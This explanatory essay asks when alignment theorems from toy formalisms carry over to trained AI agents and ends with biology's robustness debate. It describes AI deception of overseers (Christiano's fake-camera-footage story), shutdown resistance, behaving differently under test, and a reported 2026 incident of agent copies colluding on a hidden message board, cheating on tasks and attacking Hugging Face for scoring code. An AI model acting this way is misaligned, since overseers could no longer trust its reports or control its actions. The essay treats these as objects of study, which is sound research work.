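# When results proved in toy formalisms transfer to real AI agents

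## What is a toy formalism, and what would it mean for its results to carry over?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some researchers in the field describe an agent and its surroundings mathematically and prove theorems about how the agent will behave. A *toy formalism* is a mathematical setting kept simple so that such proofs are possible. The *target system* is the real system the researchers want to learn about. Today that is usually a *learned system*, an AI whose behaviour comes from training a neural network rather than from rules a designer wrote.

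A toy formalism can be as small as five rooms in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with an agent that starts in room 2 and moves one room left or right each turn. The game ends when the agent reaches room 1, which earns a reward of 2, or room 5, which earns 10. No other move earns anything. Each turn of delay multiplies a reward by γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reaching room 5 takes three moves, two more than reaching room 1, so going right is worth 10γ² and going left is worth 2. This gives a small theorem: if γ is above √0.2, or about 0.45, every agent that maximises its expected reward goes right. For example, when γ is 0.9, going right is worth 8.1, compared with 2 for going left.

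An engineer might instead ask a language-model agent to fix a billing error in a company's software. The agent reads the ticket, searches the code, runs some tests, edits three files and posts a note to the team. Nobody could list all the states of its environment, it sees only a small part of that environment, and it receives no reward when it posts the note. It is far from obvious what a proof about the first agent implies about this one.

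### States, rewards and policies

The corridor is a Markov decision process, the standard formalism for choice over time. It consists of states (the rooms), actions (left and right), transitions from one state to the next, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state, and the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that a process with finitely many states, actions and rewards has at least one optimal policy.

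The expected worth of an action is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a coin flip decided whether room 5 held 10 or nothing, the walk right would have an expected worth of 4.05 and would still be worth more than the step left. Economists and philosophers call the worth of an outcome its utility, and an agent that always picks the action with the highest average maximises expected utility. Maximising expected reward is the special case in which utility is the discounted sum of rewards.

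Markov decision processes can describe a wide range of environments. In his lecture notes *Specification*, Van Roy (2025) writes a text conversation as one. The agent's actions are its messages, a language model generates the replies, and the state is that model's internal memory of the exchange. He also treats any such process as a hypothesis about how an environment changes, which seems the right attitude. His earlier notes, *Foundations for Reinforcement Learning* (Van Roy, 2024), point out that any environment becomes a Markov decision process if the entire history counts as the state. The company's software therefore qualifies. But a history always grows, so no state recurs, and theorems about a finite set of states, or about where an agent eventually settles, no longer apply.

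### Why a trained agent need not be an optimal one

Nobody computes an optimal policy for an agent like the one fixing the billing error. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an exact solution requires known dynamics, enough computing power and states with the Markov property, and real problems rarely meet all three conditions. Backgammon has clear rules but about 10²⁰ states, and by the chapter's estimate, solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

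Developers train a neural network instead, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model, they first adjust the weights until the network predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand little about how these stages together shape a model's final values and behaviour.

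This can go wrong even in the corridor. Suppose an untrained network happens to favor moving left. It steps left, earns 2, and the update makes it more likely to go left again. Trips to room 5, already rare, become rarer. If training stops after a few hundred games, the agent may never have seen room 5 and may collect 2 when 8.1 was available. Some learning rules have convergence theorems that guarantee an optimal policy eventually, but for an agent that learns by trial and error, the usual conditions include trying every action repeatedly in every state. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent in the real world that tried everything once would quickly destroy itself. He concludes that the theorems do not apply to real-world agents "even in spirit". On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led up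 to it, and the trained agent need not be pursuing reward at all.

The score may also be the wrong one. Designers train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and on a limited range of situations. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a cow detector that developers trained and tested on photographs of cows in grassy fields. The detector may have learned to look for grass, in which case it would miss a cow on sand. Agents pose a further problem, because developers wrap the network in software that supplies tools, files and memory. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that current alignment methods deal mostly with the bare model and are unlikely to generalise to the agent built around it.

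Better training pushes agents harder towards reward, so theorems about optimal agents might become more accurate as systems improve, though they could still fail in rare situations. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expect the main conclusions of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to generalise, while granting that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. But an agent can score nearly optimally and still behave far from optimally in rare situations, because those situations hardly affect its score. The textbook's example is TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon with exceptional skill but may choose badly on a large fraction of all possible boards, the ones that never come up against experts. Alignment theorems are often about such rare situations, for instance what an agent does when somebody reaches for the off switch.

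### A theorem is a conditional

Every theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this conclusion follows". An agent that turns left in the corridor is no evidence against the theorem about walking right, because it does not maximise expected reward and so the theorem does not cover it. Observing a real agent can show that a theorem's assumptions are false of that agent, but it cannot refute a correct proof. When the assumptions are false of an agent, the proof gives no reason to expect the conclusion to hold for it.

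Results that rest on an unproved conjecture are also vulnerable because they all lose their support at once if the conjecture is refuted. Computer scientists had shown that many problems must be slow to solve if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponentially growing time. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and all those results lost their support. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that their conclusions may still be true. An *idealization* is an assumption that researchers make despite knowing that it is false of the target. It fails more locally, since an assumption such as perfect play may describe one agent very badly and another fairly well.

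### Three kinds of assumption

Every toy formalism contains false assumptions, so it helps to know the purpose of each. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), the philosophers Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni sort assumptions into three kinds, all of which appear in a model of a falling bowling ball.

The school formula for a ball dropped from rest is d = ½gt², where d is the distance fallen, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes that gravity accelerates the ball. This is a *substantial assumption*, one that states the causal mechanism the modeller cares about. It has to be true, and the mechanism has to be strong enough to matter. The formula also ignores the air. This is a *Galilean assumption*, which sets a disturbing factor to zero so that one mechanism can be studied alone. Finally, the formula treats g as the same at every height, although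 gravity weakens by about three parts in ten million for each metre climbed. Nobody has a theory in which this constancy causes anything. It is a *tractability assumption*, made to keep the algebra short.

The formula is very nearly right for a bowling ball dropped from a rooftop but useless for a feather, even though gravity accelerates both equally. When an astronaut dropped a feather and a hammer together in 1971 on the Moon, where there is no air, they landed together. So the substantial assumption, about gravity, is true of the feather, while the Galilean assumption, that there is no air, is badly false on Earth and can be corrected by adding air resistance to the model. Kuorikoski and colleagues insist that some parts of a model can be true while others are not.

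They also argue that fragility is alarming only when a result changes because the modeller swapped one mathematical convenience for another, since the result was then probably an artefact of the convenience. A modeller whose result changes after adding air to the model has learned something about the effect of air.

The assumptions of an alignment theorem are harder to sort. The substantial assumption is usually that the agent chooses actions for their expected reward. The assumption that time passes in separate steps is plainly there for tractability, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* says in a footnote. Optimality is difficult to classify. A theorist can defend it as a Galilean assumption, which removes the agent's mistakes to isolate its incentives. But it also helps make the proof possible, because optimal policies satisfy neat equations that learned policies do not. Kuorikoski and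 colleagues warn that one assumption can play two roles and that modellers often cannot tell in advance which role matters.

### What would count as carrying over

A result about a toy formalism *transfers* when it also holds, exactly or nearly, for the target system. Researchers use the term in three senses, which differ greatly in strength.

In the strictest sense, a result carries over when its assumptions are true of the target system, so the theorem applies without further argument. This happens with small, fully specified systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by exhaustive search, but rarely with learned systems.

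More often, some assumptions fail but the conclusion still holds for the same reason, as with the bowling ball in air, which gravity still brings down. The reason matters because it affects which remedies work. Suppose a language-model agent resists being switched off because its training text was full of stories about machines that do so. Its behaviour matches the theorems on which a goal-directed agent protects itself to reach its goal, but the mechanism is different. Editing out the stories might cure the language-model agent and do nothing for the goal-directed one. The best evidence for this sort of transfer is often a new proof from weaker assumptions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) does this for the power-seeking theorems, replacing optimality with a looser condition on how an agent makes decisions. Someone must then check whether the target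 system meets that condition.

In the weakest sense of carrying over, the result only suggests a mechanism to look for. A researcher proves that some incentive exists in a toy world, then checks whether trained agents respond to anything like it. All the evidence about the real system comes from that check. This is fine as long as nobody later cites the proof as evidence about the real system.

### What each form of result needs

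How much has to be true of the target also depends on the form of the result.

A guarantee is a proof that everything meeting certain conditions will behave well, such as the proof that a machine uncertain about its user's wishes will accept shutdown. To rely on a guarantee, one needs every assumption to hold of the target or to be replaceable by one that does. Otherwise the guarantee no longer applies, though the target may still behave well. Even a guarantee that applies can be unusable in practice. Van Roy proves, for all Markov decision processes with bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, that a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals the expected discounted sum of the losses from its individual choices. The left-turning agent in the corridor falls short by 6.1, all of it lost in one move. The theorem does not assume that the agent is optimal, so it can cover trained agents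 too. But using it requires knowing the optimal values, which nobody can compute for a company's software.

Counterexamples require much less. The corridor alone refutes the claim that a reward-maximising agent always takes the nearest reward, because a claim about all agents includes agents in toy worlds. Turner and colleagues likewise give a small environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, to rule out an over-simple reading of their own theorems. A counterexample does not show that the failure is common or that it occurs in any real system. To establish either, one has to find the failure in the target. A defender of the refuted claim can also narrow it, for example to realistic environments, and the toy does not settle whether the narrower claim is true.

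An impossibility proof shows that no method of a certain kind can achieve a certain end. The classic example is dividing an arbitrary angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recalls that for a long time people were sure this was impossible but had no proof, and no idea what such a proof would look like. The eventual proof covers only exact trisection with a compass and an unmarked ruler. The task becomes possible if the ruler has two marks on it. An unmarked ruler is also enough for an approximation, since repeated bisection gives a quarter of the angle, a sixteenth, a sixty-fourth and so on, and adding these together comes as close to a third as needed. An impossibility proof about AI applies to real designers only if they are limited to the tools it covers and need exactly the result it rules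 out.

The last form is a claim about what most agents do, which depends on how the agents are counted. Suppose the two rewards in the corridor are random numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. With γ at 0.9, stepping left is optimal in about 60 per cent of cases. Now suppose the designers want the agent to walk the length of the corridor, so they always put the larger reward in room 5. Walking right is then optimal in 81 per cent of cases, so most optimal agents now go right in the same five rooms. For such a claim to carry over to a real system, the method of counting has to resemble the way designers' choices and training produce real agents. The power-seeking theorems give equal weight to every way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some of these arrangements may be more likely than others, since designers usually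 try to specify a good reward function.

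## How do alignment theorists choose what to leave out?

A full mathematical description of the agent that fixes the billing error would have to cover billions of network weights, the company's codebase and the people who read the agent's note. Nobody could prove much about that, so theorists leave most of it out. They leave things out for different reasons, and the reason for an omission affects where a result is likely to fail.

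### Unlimited computing power

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfect chess. It would list every possible continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. No computer could finish the list, but the description defines perfect play, and many practical chess programs search some of the same continuations and estimate how the rest would turn out.

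The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did something similar for intelligence in general. In 2000 he introduced AIXI, an equation for an agent in an unknown environment. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. The agent discards every program that conflicts with what it has observed, averages over the rest by weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In the corridor without a map, AIXI would explore whenever the remaining programs made exploring look worthwhile. No real computer can do this calculation exactly, however long it runs.

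The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, built much of its early programme around idealised agents like this one. According to the book chapter *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, researchers began in the 2000s to replace speculation about AI risk with decision theory and Bayesian probability. MIRI argued that if nobody can say how to build a safe machine even with unlimited computing power, then researchers are missing an idea that faster hardware will not supply.

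AIXI exposes one such gap. It considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains an exact copy of AIXI. It therefore treats itself as outside the world and cannot properly represent the fact that an anvil dropped on its hardware would destroy it. More computing power would not help. MIRI's researchers went on to study how an agent could reason about a world that contains it.

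MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this way of working in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a 2018 dialogue set in a world with rockets but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth, from the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon's place in the sky may not reach the Moon. Her institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Nobody intends to fire the cannonball, but Beth argues that people who cannot solve this problem are too confused to steer a rocket.

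*An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later essay, acknowledges that Newtonian mechanics would be very useful for reaching the Moon but not sufficient, because many of the other problems were at least as difficult. The analogy itself also has a problem, because air only disturbs a cannonball, while limited computing power may shape most of what a learned system does. Training finds shortcuts that stand in for exhaustive calculation, and those shortcuts may explain most of the system's behavior. An agent with unlimited computing power doesn't need them, so studying it may reveal little about them.

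AIXI's behaviour also depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of programs, which Hutter's definition leaves open. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of language can make AIXI follow almost any fixed rule of behaviour, provided the rule keeps earning some reward. The bad language gives great weight to programs in which breaking the rule ends all reward for good, so AIXI never breaks it and never finds out what would happen if it did. Kuorikoski and colleagues find this kind of fragility alarming, because the language is only a mathematical convenience.

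### The worst case

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, leaves out the facts about how neural networks learn. He wants to prevent "egregious misalignment", by which he means an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on what networks learn, how they generalise and how both change as networks get larger. Nobody knows these things about future systems, so in his 2021 essay *My research methodology* he looks for a training method that would work however the facts turn out. He proposes a method, tries to think of a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, and drops or repairs the method if he finds one.

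One of Christiano's examples is an AI that plans using predicted video. A network predicts what a set of cameras would record after each possible course of action. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. In Christiano's failure story, the first network comes to model the world better than the raters do. One possible plan is to gather resources in ways no rater would notice, then use them to feed the cameras convincing fake footage. The fake footage looks better than footage of any real future, so the AI picks that plan. Christiano thinks something like this is likely eventually, but his method only requires it to be plausible.

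He is also not satisfied with using AI assistants, or AIs that debate each other, to point out what raters miss. The planning AI may have learned about off-camera events through a search too large to divide into pieces that an assistant could check.

He also tests the failure stories. In one, an AI predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom and never learns how atoms relate to anything people care about. He found this story inconsistent, because the computer running the simulation would have to be part of the simulation. But a milder version, in which the AI's model is merely alien to people, caused the same problem.

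Christiano tests a training method by looking for a situation where it would fail. A toy case is enough for this, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that the method works in every situation. AIXI's defenders have no equally strong justification for using toy cases. Christiano also finds it quicker to think of one failure than to work out how an algorithm usually behaves.

A worst-case standard can reject methods that would have worked. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the simplex method, a standard procedure for problems such as scheduling an oil refinery, can take exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems. Companies kept using it because such problems almost never arise in practice. Similarly, a training method might be safe only because of regularities in what real networks learn. Christiano replies that he has not seen an alignment scheme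 that works because cognition is complex, and that a scheme that fails on simple cognition will probably fail on complex cognition too. That seems right for the schemes he discusses, but it may not hold for future ones.

The other difficulty is that "plausible" is vague. Christiano calls the problem statement "incredibly imprecise", and he sometimes rules out a failure story by adding an assumption about the world. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether a method had failed. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent. Even if he found one, he did not expect to prove it safe, and he expected the applied work to be much larger than the theoretical work.

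### What can be solved

Many theorists choose small decision processes in which the agent sees the whole state, because they can solve them. In the corridor, the agent chooses between two options in each of three rooms, so only eight policies always make the same choice in the same room, few enough for a patient reader to check them all.

Now suppose the lights are off and steps sometimes fail, so the agent is unsure which room it is in. Its best action depends on the probability of being in each room, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values. Efficient algorithms exist for finite processes that the agent fully observes. But in 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that when the agent sees only part of the state, planning even a limited number of steps ahead is, in general, as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

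Theorists can still learn general lessons from small cases. A programmer who understands why a sorting routine works on five numbers can be confident that it works on a million, because the longer list only repeats the same steps. The argument fails if something new appears as the system grows.

In the standard textbook setting, everyone can see the entire state, so an agent cannot hide it or mislead anyone about it. A theorist who studies only this setting can prove a great deal about which states an agent prefers, but nothing about concealing the state from a supervisor. Critics of theoretical work often complain that theorists choose problems for their tractability. The complaint is fair here, because concealment is central to Christiano's camera story.

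### Observable behaviour

Jonathan Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that an agent performs well, without assuming anything about its inner workings, and ask what must follow. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that stays close to optimal across a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment (a model of what causes what).

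*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel and colleagues, drops the changes and considers an agent that can pursue many goals. Its main theorem has two parts to its premise:

- The environment is a finite, fully observed decision process with at least two actions. Its probabilities stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- For every goal made of up to n steps, where n is more than 1, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A perfect agent has a δ of 0.

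It follows that the agent's choices are enough to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. If an action leads to a given state with true probability p, the reconstructed value differs from p by at most √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof works by offering the agent a choice of goals. Suppose an action sometimes opens a door. An experimenter tells the agent to try it 100 times and gives it two ways to succeed: the door opens at most 30 times, or it opens more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one with its first move. A competent agent picks the more likely one, so its first move shows which is more likely. The experimenter then raises the threshold from 30 until the choice flips. If it flips at around 62, the door opens on about 62 per cent of attempts. For n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.07.

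This setting is attractive because its premise about the agent concerns behaviour, which people can observe. It does not matter whether the agent is a neural network or what its developers rewarded. But the premise requires competence at every goal up to a given length, while language-model agents are very good at some tasks and poor at others. The billing agent also sees only a little of its environment. Richens and colleagues did recover accurate models from trained agents in a small environment even when the agents failed badly at some goals, which suggests that the recovery procedure needs less competence than the theorem assumes.

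The conclusion is also easy to overstate. Someone who can watch enough of the agent's choices can reconstruct the probabilities, but this does not show that the network stores them explicitly and uses them to plan. The paper proves that this reconstruction is impossible in general if the agent is competent only at single-step goals. Knowing that an agent has a good model of the world also does not reveal what it will use the model for.

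### Formal proposals from 2025 and 2026

Theorists have continued to publish formal results as AI systems have become more capable, and several recent proposals combine these reasons.

In the first of two results published in 2025, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, human or artificial, exchange messages until they approximately agree about M objectives. He proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε), where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Under further assumptions about how the agents communicate, the minimum also grows in proportion to the number of distinguishable states. Fifty yes-or-no facts about an environment give about 10¹⁵ states.

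Nayebi's agents, like AIXI, are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Theorists usually make such favourable assumptions to show that something can be done, but Nayebi makes them to show that something is hard. If ideal reasoners need a certain number of bits, worse reasoners will need at least as many. The same argument justifies unrealistic assumptions in any proof of difficulty where reality only makes the task harder.

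The bound still describes the worst case, and human values may have enough structure to be easier. The bits may also be easy to obtain. A training text of 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, holds on the order of 10¹⁵ bits, and much of what people value may be in that text. Nayebi answers that training has to settle the same ambiguity at some stage, whoever does the work. But his theorem doesn't measure how hard the bits are to obtain, so it cannot show that alignment takes too many resources in practice.

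Nayebi concludes that designers should aim for a small set of objectives. His second paper proposes five for a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown. In order of priority, the agent must defer to people, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do its task. It may never sacrifice a higher objective for a lower one. Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises these objectives in this order is corrigible, even over many steps and with only partial information. If the agent learns or plans imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failure rises in proportion to the errors.

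Strict priorities are hard to apply under uncertainty, because almost any action might change the chance that the off switch keeps working by one part in a billion, and an agent that acted on such small changes would never get to its task. Nayebi avoids this problem by applying the four safety objectives only to the agent's next step. An agent can satisfy the first, for example, by waiting for approval. The proof therefore requires an agent that looks one step ahead for safety and many steps ahead for its task. He leaves open whether developers can build this into current language models at a reasonable cost.

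In *Alignment via Generalization* (October 2026), Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua propose a framework that comes closer to real systems by requiring less. They call it Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how well a system trained on examples will do on new ones. They chose to build on that theory partly because it already exists. They assume a large population of requirements instead of one training score. Each requirement has its own loss measure, range of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover imitation of ordinary driving and another collisions in rare hazards. Once the car meets the first requirement, imitating people more closely brings no further credit, so it cannot make up for hitting a pedestrian.

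One theorem shows how to check a finished system. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and an evaluator draws 120 requirements at random and tests the system on 35 fresh examples of each. If the system violates more than 5 per cent of all requirements by a margin of over 0.1, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 120. The theorem assumes nothing about how the system learned or what goes on inside it, so it can apply literally to a trained network. But the requirements must be drawn at random from the right population, and nobody has a list of everything people want from an AI. The theorem also covers only the situations tested. If the system can tell tests from real use and behaves differently, passing is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open the harder question of when training on some requirements will produce a system that meets the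 others.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only estimates the probability that statements are true, in an attempt to avoid building an agent with goals. The training data present most text as claims that somebody made, so a sentence expressing a wish to survive is evidence about its author rather than a pattern to imitate. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. A separate guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, is too likely to contribute to a specified harm.

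The remaining danger is that training might happen to produce a predictor that underestimates harm in just the pattern needed to cause it. Bengio and colleagues bound that probability by taking the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and multiplying it by the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous at every level, and training multiplies the share by at most 100, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in 10,000.

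The proof takes only a few lines, and the main difficulty is arguing that both numbers are small. They argue that the first is small because serious harm needs many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if its guardrail misses the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations. If each miss had a probability of 1 in 100 and the misses were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as a rough illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a single network's errors are likely to share causes. A network that has learned to underrate slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason.

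They argue that the second number is small because training does not reward predictors for consequences, so it does not directly favour dangerous ones. Neither number can be computed in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors at one level of loss would refute a claim that the first number is small, but failing to find any would not establish it. They also leave out misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents that other people build on the predictor.

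### The dispute over whether theorems are worth proving

The main argument for this work is that the systems that worry theorists most do not exist yet, so nobody can test them. Nora Ammann, who co-founded the research organisation PIBBSS, says in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, that researchers have no empirical access to future AI systems but still want progress that does not depend on luck. She advises being suspicious of any single analogy or stand-in and having more confidence in conclusions that hold across several of them, which is close to what biologists call robustness analysis. In Conjecture's *epistemological vigilance for alignment*, Adam Shimi lists direct access to the thing under study among the assumptions of ordinary science that fail in alignment research.

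Theorists have occasionally proved useful results about machines before anyone could build them. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. No general-purpose electronic computer existed, and his imaginary machine had an unlimited memory tape, which no real computer has. The result is still a reason for programmers not to expect a perfect automatic checker for arbitrary software. But Turing's machine already had the feature that mattered, the ability to run any program, while alignment theorists have to guess which features of future AI will matter.

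The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks alignment theorists guess badly about what to leave out. His *AI Alignment is the Default* responds to *AI 2040*, which proposes pausing AI development at a high level of capability and using the AI to study alignment. Decker compares alignment to aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next fault. They do not, he says, work on making flying saucers safe. He points out that in the 2000s, writers on the forum LessWrong imagined AI as a discrete program with goals and did not anticipate machine learning. He grants that they identified the basic problem of an AI doing things people do not want. A reader replied that the pause would begin once capable systems existed, so researchers would have real systems to study. That answers Decker's objection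 to the plan, but not his objection to proofs about systems nobody has built.

The blog Astral Codex Ten replied that faults in an aeroplane do not cooperate or hide, and that AI belongs somewhere between aeroplanes and people. It cites an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on 898 hacking tasks. About 1,200 copies, which were supposed to work separately, set up a shared message board. They worked out that some tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat. Several hundred then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, hoping to find the code that scored them. These agents had already been through ordinary alignment training. According to Astral Codex Ten, punishing agents for the cheating that people catch may teach them to avoid being caught.

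The incident counts against Decker's confidence that patching will be enough. It also supports his view of how people learn about AI, since investigators discovered what the agents had done by examining real systems, and no theorem had predicted the message board. Theory can also omit details that matter. For example, a proof might treat training as a continuous process, while real training moves in finite steps and could reach a different result.

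Aviation relies on theory more than Decker allows. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that commercial aviation aims for a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour, and that aircraft makers must provide strong evidence before an aircraft enters service. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so test flights can't confirm the figure. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and use a model to calculate how often they will fail together. If an aircraft's three hydraulic systems fail independently, each once in a thousand hours, the model gives a rate of one in a billion hours for all three failing in the same hour.

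In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems at once. The systems were not independent, because their pipes ran close together near that engine. Testing each system separately would not have revealed this dependence. After the crash revealed it, the manufacturer added a valve to preserve fluid in one of the systems. Navaie argues that alignment researchers cannot ethically test to failure when a failure could harm a whole civilisation. For the gravest risks, they would have to find false assumptions before an accident.

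## Can false models that agree support a true conclusion? The debate in biology

Biologists have argued since the 1960s about robustness analysis, the method that Ammann's advice resembles. Much like alignment theorists, they could solve only false models and couldn't work out how much each falsehood mattered. A physicist who ignores air resistance on a falling ball can use a deeper theory to estimate the error roughly. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, points out that population biologists have no comparable theory, so they need another way to decide which results to trust.

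### Levins's proposal

In the 1960s, geneticists modelled how one population evolves in a constant environment. Ecologists modelled several species in a changing environment but ignored evolution. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, wanted to study the evolution of several species in a changing environment. He guessed that a faithful model would need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measured quantities, some of which would take a lifetime each to measure. The computers of the time could not have solved the equations. Even if they had, the solution would have been a mass of symbols that nobody could interpret.

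So biologists have to simplify. Levins argued that they cannot make a model as general, realistic and precise as they want all at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring one stock of fish carefully and predicting its numbers over a short period. Physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They wrote exact equations for predators and prey of any kind and hoped that the errors would be small or would cancel. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They assumed only that a curve rises or bends in a certain direction, and predicted only which of two things would be larger. Most alignment theorems resemble the physicists' equations because they are exact and cover many environments, but don't describe any of them realistically.

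Even a vague model contains artificial assumptions, and it is often hard to tell which results depend on them. Levins contrasted this with reading a map, where everyone knows that distances correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. His remedy was to build several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He called a result that holds in all of them a *robust theorem*, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". According to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, the phrase echoes old advice to left-wing readers of mainstream newspapers.

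Levins's main example is about how specialised a species should be. Suppose a specialist leaves 3 offspring in wet conditions and 0.2 in dry ones, while a generalist leaves 1.2 in either. If every animal encounters wet and dry patches equally often, the specialist does better, with an average of 1.6. But if wet years alternate with dry years, the numbers multiply. Over two years the specialist's population shrinks to 0.6 of its original size, while the generalist's grows to 1.44. Levins used three models to reach the same conclusion, that uncertainty over time favours species that can live in a wide range of conditions. One model had two distinct environments, one had a continuous range of them, and one included simple genetics.

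Levins also gave an example of a result he did not trust, even though two models agreed on it. The standard equation for a growing population implies that species that breed faster have smaller populations on average. The biologist Egbert Leigh had derived the same result from equations for many interacting predators and prey. Levins noticed that both derivations depended on an unintended feature of the equations, in which a high growth rate also makes a population crash faster when it is too large. Outside predation can reverse the result. If the environment supports 1,000 animals and predators kill a fifth of the population per unit of time, a species with a growth rate of 0.4 settles at 500 and one with a growth rate of 1 settles at 800. He concluded that the result was too fragile to count as a biological fact.

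### The Volterra principle

The standard example in the later debate comes from the records of Adriatic fish markets. The zoologist Umberto D'Ancona studied these records for the years around the First World War, which greatly reduced fishing. At Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia, sharks, rays and similar predators rose from about 12 per cent of the catch in 1914 to about 36 per cent in 1918, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1923, after fishing had picked up again. D'Ancona asked the mathematician Vito Volterra why less fishing should favour the predators.

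Volterra answered with a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka had found independently. If V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, then:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Prey multiply at rate r when there are no predators. Each predator catches a fraction a of the prey per unit of time and turns each catch into b new predators. Predators die at rate m. Suppose r is 1, a is 0.1, b is 0.5 and m is 0.5.

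The populations stay constant when both right-hand sides are zero. The first equation then gives P = r/a, which is 10 predators. The second gives V = m/(ab), which is 10 prey. So the growth rate of the prey determines the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators determines the number of prey.

A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers the prey's growth rate to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate to 0.7. The new equilibrium has 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators and 0.7/0.05 = 14 prey, so there are more prey than before even though the poison kills them. At first both populations shrink, each losing 2 animals per unit of time. But once there are fewer than 8 predators, the prey breed faster than the predators and the poison together can kill them.

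In this model the populations usually circle around the equilibrium indefinitely, but their averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium values. The prey return to their original number after each cycle, so their growth rate per head, r − aP, must average zero, which means the number of predators, P, must average r/a. The same argument applied to the predators' growth rate gives the average number of prey.

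The ratio of predators to prey is rb/m, so anything that lowers r and raises m shifts the ratio towards the prey. This is the *Volterra principle*. Fishing works like the poison because it kills both predators and prey. A war that stops the fishing shifts the ratio back towards the predators, which agrees with D'Ancona's records.

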